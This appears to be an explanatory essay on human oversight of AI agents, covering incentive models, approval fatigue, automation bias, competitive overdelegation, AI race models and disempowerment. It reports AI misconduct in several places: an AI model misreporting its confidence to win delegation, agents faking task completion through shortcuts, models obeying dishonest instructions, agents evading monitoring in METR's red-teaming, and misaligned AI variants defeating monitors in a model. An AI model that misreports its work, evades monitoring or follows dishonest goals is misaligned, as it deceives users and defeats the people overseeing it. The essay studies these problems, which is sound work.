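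If the AI agent gets 2% of the month's 2,000 invoices wrong, the clerk reads them all and misses eight of the 40 errors, which cost the company $4,000. When a software update cuts the error rate to 1%, the clerk stops reading, all 20 errors get through, and the company loses $10,000. Even if the company makes good use of the clerk's saved time, which is worth $4,000, it is $2,000 worse off with the better agent.

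In Aghion and Tirole's model, a manager searches less when his boss is also investigating. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) puts an AI system in the boss's place and works out when an organisation would, for this reason, prefer a less reliable AI.

Suppose the purchasing manager and the AI are both looking for a steel supplier. The best supplier would earn the company $100,000, and the manager's favourite $90,000. The AI finds the best supplier with probability *E*. The manager finds his favourite with probability *e*, and the effort lowers his own payoff by *e*²/2. His favourite is worth 1 to him, and the AI's choice is worth 0.5. If neither finds a supplier, no one gains anything.

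If the AI has the final say, the manager's search matters only when the AI finds nothing, so he chooses *e* = 1 − *E*. If the manager has the final say, searching also lets him replace the AI's choice with his own, and he chooses *e* = 1 − *E*/2.

| Chance that the AI finds the best supplier | Manager's chance of success if the AI decides | Company's profit | Manager's chance of success if he decides | Company's profit |
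|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 100% | $90,000 |
| 50% | 50% | $72,500 | 75% | $80,000 |
| 80% | 20% | $83,600 | 60% | $86,000 |
| 90% | 10% | $90,900 | 55% | $90,000 |
| 100% | 0% | $100,000 | 50% | $95,000 |

An AI that succeeds half the time costs this company at least $10,000, no matter who makes the decision. The company gains from having an AI only if the AI succeeds more than about 89% of the time. Athey and colleagues also describe an "antagonistic" AI, which recommends options the manager dislikes so that he will search harder to avoid them.

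These figures apply to a manager whose effort responds strongly to the AI. Athey and colleagues prove that the organisation always prefers a more reliable AI if effort responds weakly enough, or if the manager's interests are far enough from its own. They also hold the manager's pay fixed, so the organisation has no other way to motivate him. In practice, an organisation that deliberately used a worse AI to keep someone attentive would have to accept the AI's additional mistakes.

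In a 2022 working paper, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua reported an early experiment in which 181 professional recruiters each assessed 44 applications for mathematical ability, which is hard to judge from a résumé. Recruiters given a more accurate AI assistant made less accurate assessments than those given a less accurate one. The recruiters with the more accurate assistant also spent less time on each application and accepted the AI's recommendation more often. The AI systems are now several generations old, but the result is more about the recruiters' behaviour than the software.

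### Workers who delegate more than their employer wants

The clerk had to review whatever the AI agent did. Many workers also choose which tasks to give an agent, and their reasons for delegating can differ from their employer's.

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, studies this choice for AI systems that do well on one task and fail on another that looks similar. He compares such a system to a bridge with a safe two-metre span and an eight-metre span that sags. The average span is five metres, but people crossing the bridge spend 80% of their time on the long span, so the average they experience is 6.8 metres. Similarly, a test with one question for each area of knowledge understates how often users run into the areas where the system is weak.

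Suppose a flawless answer from the AI would gain the employer $100 compared with the worker doing the task alone, but errors cost $110 on average. The employer then loses $10 on each delegated task. If delegating saves the worker $25 worth of effort, the worker will still delegate, and would continue until errors cost more than $125. In Gans's main case, users experience twice the average error found in a test of the AI, so an employer relying on that test would expect errors to cost only $55 and may not realise there is a problem.

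This result depends on the employer placing no value on the worker's saved effort. An employer with other useful work for the worker would count part of the $25 as its own gain and object to fewer of these choices.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) also lets the worker decide how carefully to check. A worker who delegates can look for errors and redo the task after finding one. In the paper's example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while the employer gains 14 and loses 12.

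If doing the task takes the worker 2.5 units of effort, working alone is worth 8 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 − 2.5 = 2 to the worker. Delegating without checking is worth 8 × 0.65 − 6 × 0.35 = 3.1. A worker who is poor at spotting errors therefore delegates and doesn't check. The value to the employer, after subtracting 30% of the worker's effort, falls from 6.75 to 4.9. A worker who spots errors easily also delegates, but catches about 70% of them, and the value to the employer rises to about 9.3.

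Nobody in this model is careless or overestimates the AI. Behaviour can still change abruptly, because a worker who gains by delegating one such task gains by delegating all of them. Huang and colleagues also find that improving the AI can lower the quality of some workers' output, as it did with the clerk.

Workers often have to rely partly on the agent's own estimate of its chances of success. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) prove that honest reporting cannot be an equilibrium in a model where the agent earns a fee whenever the user delegates. If the user believed every report, an agent facing a hard task could claim to be confident, and its failure would look like bad luck.

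They then gave a language model this role and told it the true probability of success. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it was likely to fail. By their calculation, such misreporting eliminates 68% of the gains from delegation, mostly because the reports no longer contain the information the user needs. The researchers supplied the incentive, so the 56% does not measure how often ordinary AI agents exaggerate. But the result does give reviewers reason to be wary of using an agent's stated confidence to choose what to check.

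### What people approve and when they interrupt

Most data on how people supervise AI agents comes from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares newer and more experienced users. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.)

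Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent. New users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, approving fewer actions is compatible with good oversight. The Decoder, a technology news site, was less impressed by the increase in interventions and wrote that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

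The data cannot show whether experienced users oversee the agent better. Users who approve each action can refuse a bad one, but those who have turned approvals off can only interrupt, so interruptions would rise as more users turned approvals off, even if both groups were equally attentive. Many interruptions also have little to do with safety. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply technical context or a correction, and another 17% came from users who found the agent slow or excessive. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

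Other companies' agents that run on Anthropic's models seem to get less human oversight on harder work. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. However, only 0.8% of all actions appeared irreversible. Claude, Anthropic's own model, made these classifications, and Anthropic could not see any checks its customers made later.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. A careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe, so that figure alone does not prove inattention. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, approves about 99% of the actions it examines.

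An experiment that Anthropic commissioned is more informative. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

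This fits automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, but boredom could also explain it. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they worked in an environment built for the study, where mistakes could not damage their own projects. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automated check. Still, even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would miss more than half.

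Frequent approval requests can also lead people to give up oversight altogether. Trębacz and colleagues warn that frustrated users switch Codex to a mode with no restrictions. In Claude Code, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off. A company that requires approval for every action may therefore have less oversight than one that requires it only for dangerous actions.

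### Whether overseeing AI agents wears down skills

Reviewers must be able to recognise errors as well as pay attention. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation", in which operators get less practice at handling failures as machines do more of the work. After a year of only approving payments, the manufacturer's clerk may no longer know what a normal steel price looks like.

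Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current AI agents make this worse. The user has to at the same time pursue a goal, judge whether the agent's steps are safe and follow a rapid stream of plans and results. Most interfaces show what the agent is doing without helping the user decide what deserves attention. Programmers respond with shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passes its tests.

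Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop, though they do not show that it has happened. Developers use people's approvals to train and evaluate agents. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which later reviewers will find even harder to question.

Passi and Singh (2026) reached similar conclusions from fieldwork in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society. They studied a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents perform ordinary research tasks. Sometimes an agent appeared to have finished a task, and a reviewer who saw only the result could have accepted it, but the researchers found on closer inspection that the agent had taken a shortcut or misaligned the data.

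Passi and Singh list four things a human overseer needs:

- knowledge of what the agent can and cannot do
- a view of what it is doing
- control over how it works
- the ability to intervene in time

Some researchers argue that companies concentrate on users' ability to intervene and neglect three other parts of oversight. A pause button is little use to someone who cannot tell when to press it. They also observe that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent and failures are harder to notice. If the company still holds the user responsible, the user becomes what researchers call a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure they had little chance of preventing. Military officers who review targets proposed by an AI system can face the same difficulty.

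Critics answer that people will adapt to AI agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while they are under way. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people cannot adapt. The direct evidence of lost skill is also thin, consisting partly of programmers' own accounts and of early findings that people who wrote essays with a language model had weaker brain connectivity. Writing an essay is quite unlike supervising an agent, and brain connectivity doesn't measure how many errors a person catches.

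In Huang and colleagues' model, the ability to spot errors determines whether AI makes a worker more or less valuable to an employer. If a worker loses that ability through long use of AI, AI could go from raising the worker's value to lowering it without the employer noticing any change in how the work gets done.

### Principals who prefer not to look

So far we have assumed that the principal wants the reviewer to find every error. But some errors benefit the principal. If the manufacturer tells its AI agent to keep costs down and the agent starts disputing valid invoices, the company profits as long as nobody questions the disputes.

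In a 2025 *Nature* paper, *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Nils Köbis and colleagues studied how people instruct machines. Participants saw the result of a die roll and earned more for reporting a higher number. About 95% were honest when they reported the number themselves. When they wrote explicit rules for a machine that reported for them, about 75% were honest. When they could only choose a goal for the machine, on a scale between accuracy and profit, 12% to 16% chose complete honesty.

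People who chose profit as the machine's goal never had to tell it to lie. The experiment measured what people asked for, so it gives only indirect evidence about whether they would check the results. But someone who chose a vague instruction to avoid giving an uncomfortable one would have little reason to read the log afterwards.

In experiments by Köbis and colleagues, language models carried out fully dishonest instructions far more often than human agents did. Explicit, task-specific prohibitions reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it. An employer who replaces a clerk with an AI agent may therefore lose someone who would have objected to such instructions.

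Alchian and Demsetz's solution does not help here, because a clerk with a share of the company's profits has good reason to look for overpayments but also to overlook underpaid suppliers. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the person overseeing an agent should not benefit from approving its work. The company can follow this recommendation and still give the clerk a reason to check by rewarding every error found, whether it favours the company or the supplier. Participants were more honest when they wrote rules than when they set goals, which also suggests requiring principals to write explicit rules, though a quarter of the participants who did so still cheated.

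### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Mitchell and colleagues propose many ways to keep reviewers attentive, including planted errors, breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI. They based these proposals on earlier research into automation and did not test them on people overseeing AI agents.

Planted errors have the clearest theoretical support. The manufacturer's clerk had stopped reading at an error rate of 1% because errors were too rare. Suppose the company adds six forged invoices a month, blocks their payment in case the clerk misses them, and applies the same $50 penalty. The clerk now faces 26 errors in about 2,000 invoices, or 1.3%, which is enough to make reading worthwhile. The clerk catches 16 of the 20 real errors and saves the company $8,000, for $4,000 worth of reading. This achieves what Athey and colleagues sought from a less reliable AI, without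 adding real mistakes.

The experiment with 1,053 testers shows that a planted error can measure attention, but not that planting errors improves attention, because each tester saw only one planted error and had no reason to expect it. Companies can also measure attention by timing reviews, but Mitchell and colleagues point out that this is workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure. For example, a clerk who knows about the timer can leave an invoice open for three minutes without reading it.

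Breaks and rotation have some indirect support, since the testers did worse as their sessions went on. But even early in a session they caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands, so if rest only restored people to that level, they would still miss about five out of six.

Asking people to make fewer and larger decisions looks more promising. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, but only 3% of individual permission requests. They evidently read many of the plans, though they may have rejected them because they preferred a different approach rather than because they saw a danger. Approving a plan also doesn't protect users if the agent later departs from it.

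The strongest evidence favors using AI to do the checking, and it comes from companies that sell such systems. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the tester experiment, and its success rate did not fall as sessions grew longer. It caught 800 dangerous commands that the testers approved. Having the testers review every command as well would have caught only six more, raising the total from 937 to 943 out of 1,053.

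In a separate test, the AI safety company Apollo Research attacked the automated check with examples designed to defeat it. Improvements made in response reduced the share of attacks it missed from 12% to 7%. The check can also help people use their time better by leaving them few enough requests to read carefully. In an example from Trębacz and colleagues, Codex takes 10,000 actions, 720 of which the user would have to examine under manual approval. The automated reviewer examines those 720 instead, rejects seven, and stops to ask the user about three.

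An automated reviewer is itself an agent, and somebody has to find out what it misses, which is especially difficult if it shares the weaknesses of the agent it reviews. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a company that sells AI code review. In the survey, 47% said their organisations relied on AI coding agents to review code that those agents had written, and only 14% said their organisations had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. For high-stakes changes to systems already in use, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves.

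## How competition leads to too much delegation

Even a company whose reviewers do exactly what it wants may check its AI agent too little, because part of the harm from the agent's errors falls on suppliers, customers and rivals. Competition can make this worse if a firm that checks less works faster and takes business from firms that check more. In a footnote to their 2020 review, Carlier and Davidson suggested that under sharp competition, perhaps in wartime, a principal might gain on average by delegating to a risky AI system even though humanity would lose. They thought public economics, which studies the harms people impose on one another, suited this problem better than agency theory.

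### Two sources of overdelegation

A principal overdelegates by delegating more, or overseeing less, than would be best for everyone affected. Let *d* be the share of invoices that the manufacturer's AI agent pays without review. The company gains *B*(*d*), after subtracting the harm it suffers itself, and other people suffer a net harm of *X*(*d*). Let *d*<sub>own</sub> be the share that maximizes *B*(*d*), and *d*<sub>all</sub> the share that maximizes *B*(*d*) − *X*(*d*). Overdelegation is then

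*d* − *d*<sub>all</sub> = (*d* − *d*<sub>own</sub>) + (*d*<sub>own</sub> − *d*<sub>all</sub>).

The difference between *d* and *d*<sub>own</sub> comes from the company's inaccurate figures, and the difference between *d*<sub>own</sub> and *d*<sub>all</sub> comes from harm that the company has no reason to count. Suppose the agent pays 90% of invoices unreviewed (*d*). With accurate figures the company would choose 80% (*d*<sub>own</sub>), but 60% (*d*<sub>all</sub>) would be best for the company and its suppliers together. The company overdelegates by 30 percentage points, 10 because its figures are wrong and 20 because it doesn't count the harm to its suppliers.

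If a manager stops reviewing an AI agent's work because a year has passed without a large error, better figures would correct the mistake. But they would not change the mind of a manager who already knows that suppliers will bear the losses. The same is true of workers who delegate tasks against their employer's interest, because they also know that someone else will bear the losses.

### A game between two firms

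Two bookkeeping firms use AI agents to pay their clients' invoices, and together they have sales of $10 million a year. If both have people oversee the agents, each gets $5 million of the sales. A firm that drops oversight while its rival keeps it can promise faster payment, and wins $8 million. But its agent leaks suppliers' bank details more often, and fraudsters use those details to send forged invoices to both firms' clients. The firm without oversight can warn its own clients quickly, so the leaks cost it $1 million a year on average, while they cost its rival $3 million because it finds out later.

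The table shows what each firm earns in millions of dollars, with the first firm's earnings before the rival's.

| | Rival keeps oversight | Rival drops oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps oversight | 5, 5 | −1, 7 |
| Firm drops oversight | 7, −1 | 1, 1 |

If the rival keeps oversight, the firm earns $7 million by dropping it and $5 million by keeping it. If the rival drops oversight, the firm earns $1 million by dropping it too and loses $1 million by keeping it. Each firm does better by dropping oversight whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both firms drop oversight and earn $1 million each, although they would earn $5 million each if both kept it.

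Both firms have judged their situation correctly. If only one firm drops oversight, it takes $3 million in sales from its rival and causes $4 million of harm, of which it bears only a quarter. The shifted sales add nothing to the firms' combined earnings, which fall from $10 million to $6 million when one firm drops oversight and to $2 million when both do. These figures leave out what clients gain from faster payment. If that gain exceeded the $8 million lost when both firms drop oversight, dropping it would be the right choice for everyone together.

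Now suppose the law makes each firm pay for the harm it causes the other. A firm that drops oversight alone earns $4 million (7 − 3), less than the $5 million it would earn by keeping it. If the rival has dropped oversight, a firm that keeps it receives $3 million in compensation and earns $2 million (−1 + 3). If it drops oversight too, the two payments cancel out and it earns $1 million. Each firm therefore earns more by keeping oversight, whatever its rival does, and no regulator has to decide how much oversight the firms need.

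### When liability fails

Without liability, dropping oversight raises a firm's earnings by $2 million whatever its rival does. Liability therefore deters the firm from dropping oversight only if it expects to pay more than $2 million of the $3 million harm.

The firm may expect to pay less than the harm it causes because the harm exceeds what it can pay. Suppose the $3 million represents a 1% chance of a $300 million loss, and the firm could pay at most $150 million before going bankrupt. Its expected payment is then $1.5 million, so it drops oversight. The result is the same if the firm could pay in full but victims can prove who caused the harm only half the time, which is plausible when a forged invoice doesn't reveal which firm leaked the bank details. Courts also can't remedy some harm, because it occurs in a country whose judgments the firm can ignore or because no payment could make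 up for it.

Compulsory insurance solves the problem of large losses only if the insurer can tell careful firms from careless ones and has enough money to pay.

Firms also have less reason to restrain one another when the harm falls on the public. If the $3 million fell on outsiders instead of the rival, each firm would earn $4 million when both dropped oversight and $5 million when both kept it, so they would still prefer that both keep it. But if dropping oversight also saved each firm $2 million in wages, each would earn $6 million when both dropped it, and they would have no reason to agree on restraint. An industry's promise to regulate itself is therefore most credible when its members suffer from one another's failures.

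### Whether rivalry wears down oversight

The game assumes that the careless firm wins $8 million in sales. To conclude that competition will erode oversight of AI in practice, one has to accept four claims:

- Oversight costs speed.
- Faster firms win business.
- Firms that lose business copy the winners or close.
- Part of the harm from failures falls on others.

The slowdown from oversight is easiest to see when a person must approve each action, as with the clerk who spends 100 hours a month on invoices. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites research by Bastani and Cachon which found that motivating people to oversee AI well becomes prohibitively expensive as the AI grows more reliable. But oversight can also be automated. In Anthropic's experiment with professional testers, an automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than the testers did. A firm that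 replaces human approval with such a check can become both faster and safer, so competition may reduce human approval without weakening oversight as a whole.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) predict that AI systems will eventually make better and faster decisions about investment and supply chains, leaving firms that insist on strict human oversight at a serious disadvantage to faster competitors. This is a forecast based on what AI may be able to do, not a finding about firms that kept oversight and lost customers.

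Customers, insurers and courts can also punish failures. In the game, dropping oversight pays only if it raises a firm's sales above $6 million. Competition would protect oversight if enough clients avoided the careless firm to keep its sales below that. An insurer could have the same effect by charging the careless firm over $2 million more. There are signs of such caution. Small businesses have shown more interest in AI that tracks bills than in AI that pays them, and Air Canada had to compensate a customer its chatbot had misinformed.

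Customers can punish only the errors they notice, and a finished job is little evidence that the agent followed its instructions. A careless firm whose worst errors are rare could grow for years on a good record before one happened. Competition is more likely to protect oversight when errors are frequent and customers notice them quickly, as with late payments, than when errors are rare or harm people who aren't customers.

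*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) explains why people might copy those who check less. Each user either checks AI output when necessary or accepts it by default. Users do best by accepting it while others check, next best if everyone checks, worse if everyone accepts, and worst by checking while others accept. The two firms' earnings of 7, 5, 1 and −1 follow the same order. Hila calls the result "delegation lock-in", in which even users who would rather check stop because most others have stopped and checking puts them at a disadvantage.

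Hila describes the benefit of delegating as

*U*(*n*) = *P*(*n*) / *C* + *rn*,

where *n* is the number of users who delegate, *P* is the quality of the result, *C* is the effort, and *r* is the gain from doing as others do. If we measure *n* as a share of all users, suppose *C* is 1, *r* is 0.4, and quality falls from 0.8 to 0.5 as delegation spreads from almost nobody to everybody. The benefit to each user rises from 0.8 to 0.9 even though the work has become much worse.

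Hila assumes these payoffs and does not measure them. The theory also allows lock-in to break down as undetected errors accumulate, and a minority of careful users to survive alongside the rest. In business, that minority might be firms that charge more for reliability.

Competition can also select among the AI systems themselves. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models AI variants that spread in proportion to the resources they keep. Suppose aligned variants leave people 20% of the resources and misaligned ones leave nothing. If monitors catch half of the misaligned variants and take 30% of the resources of those they catch, the average penalty is 15%. That is less than the 20% aligned variants give up, so misaligned variants spread. If the monitors take 50%, the average penalty is 25%, and misaligned variants die out. Losing customers also counts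 as a penalty in this model, so misaligned variants can die out if enough customers leave them.

If the monitors come from the same population of AI systems, detection weakens as misaligned variants spread through it. In the example with a 25% penalty, misaligned variants take over once they exceed 20% of the population. This is a reason to be cautious about having AI agents review one another. However, the result depends on variants spreading in proportion to the resources they keep, whereas developers and customers currently decide which models spread.

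The claim that others bear part of the harm has the most support. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks. The experts judged AI users and the public most vulnerable, but assigned most responsibility to developers and to governance bodies such as governments and regulators. Competitive dynamics, meaning races that lead developers or states to release unsafe systems, tied for the highest average severity. The experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, within five years if current practices continued. That figure summarises opinions and covers very different disasters. However, much of the documented misconduct by AI agents has harmed their own users, who already have a reason to be careful.

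### Races to build the first powerful AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyses a more extreme kind of competition, in which only the first team to build a powerful AI wins. Each team chooses a precaution level *s* between 0 and 1, and has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and *μ*. The team with the highest skill minus precaution wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

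A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are *n* teams and none knows anyone's skill, including its own. If a team reduces its precautions by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by *ε*. The gain and loss balance when

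*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, or *s* = *μ*/(*en*).

If *μ* is at least *en*, teams take full precautions, because skill matters so much that cutting corners gains them little.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. The table uses their formulas with *μ* = 1, which means a team can make up for the largest possible gap in skill by dropping all precautions.

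| Teams | Enmity | Risk of disaster if nobody knows any skill | If each team knows only its own | If everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Greater enmity between teams raises the risk. So does having more teams, except when skill matters enough and each team knows only its own skill. More teams then reduce the risk, because a weak team is less likely to win. Information about skill also raises the risk. A team that learns it is weak has to take risks to have any chance of winning, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead.

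Human oversight of AI agents that help with the research would be one of these precautions. The model leaves out customers, courts and second chances, so it fits a race for a single decisive prize better than a market in which developers keep releasing new AI systems. It does show that the risk of a disaster that harms everyone equally may not deter anyone enough. Each team would suffer the full harm, but still accepts some risk to prevent a rival from winning.

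### A parallel result on automation

In the two-firm game, both firms suffered when their AI agents failed. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe how competition can hurt firms even when the AI does its work perfectly. A firm that replaces workers with AI saves their wages, but those workers have less to spend on the industry's products. The firm keeps all the savings but bears only part of the lost sales, because its rivals lose sales too.

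Suppose a worker costs $100 per task and AI costs $30, so automating a task saves $70. Laid-off workers recover 30% of their lost income, and workers spend half of their income on the industry's products. Each automated task therefore costs the industry 0.5 × 0.7 × $100 = $35 in sales. If the industry has five equal firms, each loses only $7 of those sales.

Suppose the cost of integrating each additional task rises steadily from $0 for the first to $100 for the last. Each firm automates until that cost reaches $70 − $7 = $63, or 63% of tasks. If the firms could act together, they would subtract the full $35 instead of $7 and automate only 35%. The gap widens with competition. A monopolist would automate 35%, two firms 52.5% each, and a very large number of firms nearly 70%.

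Firms automate too much even when they foresee the fall in sales, because each earns more by automating 63% whatever the others do. For the same reason, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a voluntary agreement among the firms would not hold. They also find that more productive AI increases the excess automation, because each firm hopes to take sales from the others, though all end up with the same share as before. Of the six policies they examine, only a tax on automation restores the best outcome for the firms together. In the example, a tax of $28 per task would make each firm account for the sales its rivals lose when it automates.

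This result is about how much work firms automate, not directly about how well they oversee it. But the incentive is similar, because in both cases a firm considers only its own share of the harm. The result also depends on how much income laid-off workers recover. If they found equally good jobs, firms would lose no sales and would have no reason to wish they had automated less.

### Gradual disempowerment

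Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from lost sales to lost influence. They observe that economies and governments serve people partly because they need human workers, and partly because people vote and choose what to buy. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. If AI did most of the work, people would lose wages and with them much of their power as consumers. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would also have less reason to listen to its citizens.

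These losses could reinforce one another, for example if companies that grew rich through automation used their money to influence policy in favour of more automation. In the milder version, people remain prosperous but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the more extreme version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford necessities.

The economy as a whole could come to depend less on people even if every AI agent obeyed its instructions and every clerk reviewed every invoice carefully. Better oversight of individual tasks would not prevent this, and neither would liability, because nobody could trace their loss of influence to a particular company's decision to delegate. Kulveit and colleagues concede that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

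The scenario requires AI to replace people across nearly all intellectual work, which no earlier technology has done. A critique of such scenarios, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), identifies a shared assumption that AI will keep advancing without interruption while people gradually lose power. The economics writer Noah Smith, whom Mohseni discusses, argues that most people might still have well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything, because the amount of AI is limited. Smith notes an exception if energy can be turned into computing, because starving people to make more AI could then be profitable. Mohseni replies that Smith's argument works only if what people add to production is worth more than the resources they need to live as well as they did before AI. The disagreement is mainly about how completely AI can replace people, which neither the two-firm game nor the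 race model can settle.

### What AI developers did in late 2026

AI developers are a useful test of whether competition weakens oversight, because they are under strong competitive pressure and their own engineers delegate heavily to AI agents.

In October 2026, AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI research and development had not accelerated significantly from end to end and that people remained involved. These findings suggest that a leading developer had not yet handed its work over to AI. They are weaker evidence that the company chose to limit delegation, because people may have stayed involved only where the AI could not manage alone. The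 88% figure also doesn't show how carefully people checked the AI's work.

A few weeks later, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded different, calling recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The company had released four models between 13 October and 18 November. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google will never fully drop human oversight of the process. A company could still reduce oversight a great deal without breaking that promise.

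Stan (2026) reports in *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause* that Anthropic called for a global mechanism to pause AI development in June 2026, when its model Claude was writing 80% of its production code. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

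Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a developer can sometimes slow down despite competition. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days. One developer's pause does little to slow the whole field, so restraint has to be mutual to have much effect. The estimate excludes any improvement in Anthropic's own security during those six weeks, so the delay could be more beneficial than the estimate suggests.

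Developers have also let outsiders examine their oversight. In October, Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in November. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

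Through such access, METR found several ways for OpenAI's internal AI agents to avoid monitoring, which it reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026). When the three-week test began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI has since said that it monitors all such runs for its most capable models. Competition may have caused the gap, or it may have been an ordinary mistake, but oversight increased while competition was intense. Two rivals also gave assessors access within about a month of each other, so developers may sometimes compete to appear careful.

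These cases show that developers can exercise some restraint despite competition. But they don't show what the developers would have done without rivals, so developers may still be overseeing their AI agents less than would be best for everyone.

### Common rules, disclosure and mutual restraint

A rule that binds all firms can work where liability fails, because a regulator can act before any harm occurs and doesn't have to trace the harm to its source. In the two-firm game, a firm gains $2 million by dropping oversight. If inspectors had a 10% chance of catching the firm, a fine of just over $20 million would make dropping oversight unprofitable on average. Both firms would then be better off than with no rule, so a firm might support a rule that it would never follow alone.

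The regulator must be able to tell real oversight from approvals given without proper review. Compliance with a rule that a person must approve every action would be easy to check, but testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Regulators could instead test how many planted errors a firm's reviewers catch, whether the reviewers are people or programs. This would also let firms adopt cheaper methods as they improve. A tax, as in the automation example, leaves firms more freedom than a rule, but the government has to estimate the harm to others to set the rate.

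Disclosure helps customers and insurers reward careful firms, but publishing how close each developer is to its next breakthrough could encourage risk-taking. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, teams take more risks when they know one another's skill. The race model does not cover publishing precautions. A developer could let assessors report how often its monitoring catches planted misconduct without revealing how capable its next AI model is.

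Rivals can sometimes restrain one another without a regulator if they compete repeatedly. Suppose each bookkeeping firm keeps oversight as long as the other does, and drops it for good once the other has dropped it. A firm that drops it earns 7 this year and 1 in every later year, instead of 5 every year. If *δ* is the weight it gives to each year relative to the one before, keeping oversight is better when

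5/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 7 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*), which means *δ* ≥ 1/3.

Most established firms care enough about the future to keep an agreement to slow down. But each must be able to see whether the other still oversees its agents, and a firm that expects one victory to end the contest has nothing to lose later by breaking the agreement. Competition law may also block such an agreement if it looks like a cartel.

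Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries or merging teams, which would reduce enmity or the number of competitors. But merging teams could concentrate power, which Saeri and colleagues' experts also ranked among the five most severe risks. With pragmatic mitigations, these experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from competitive dynamics between 5% and 10%, down from 16.6%, while their estimate for the concentration of power stayed above 10%.

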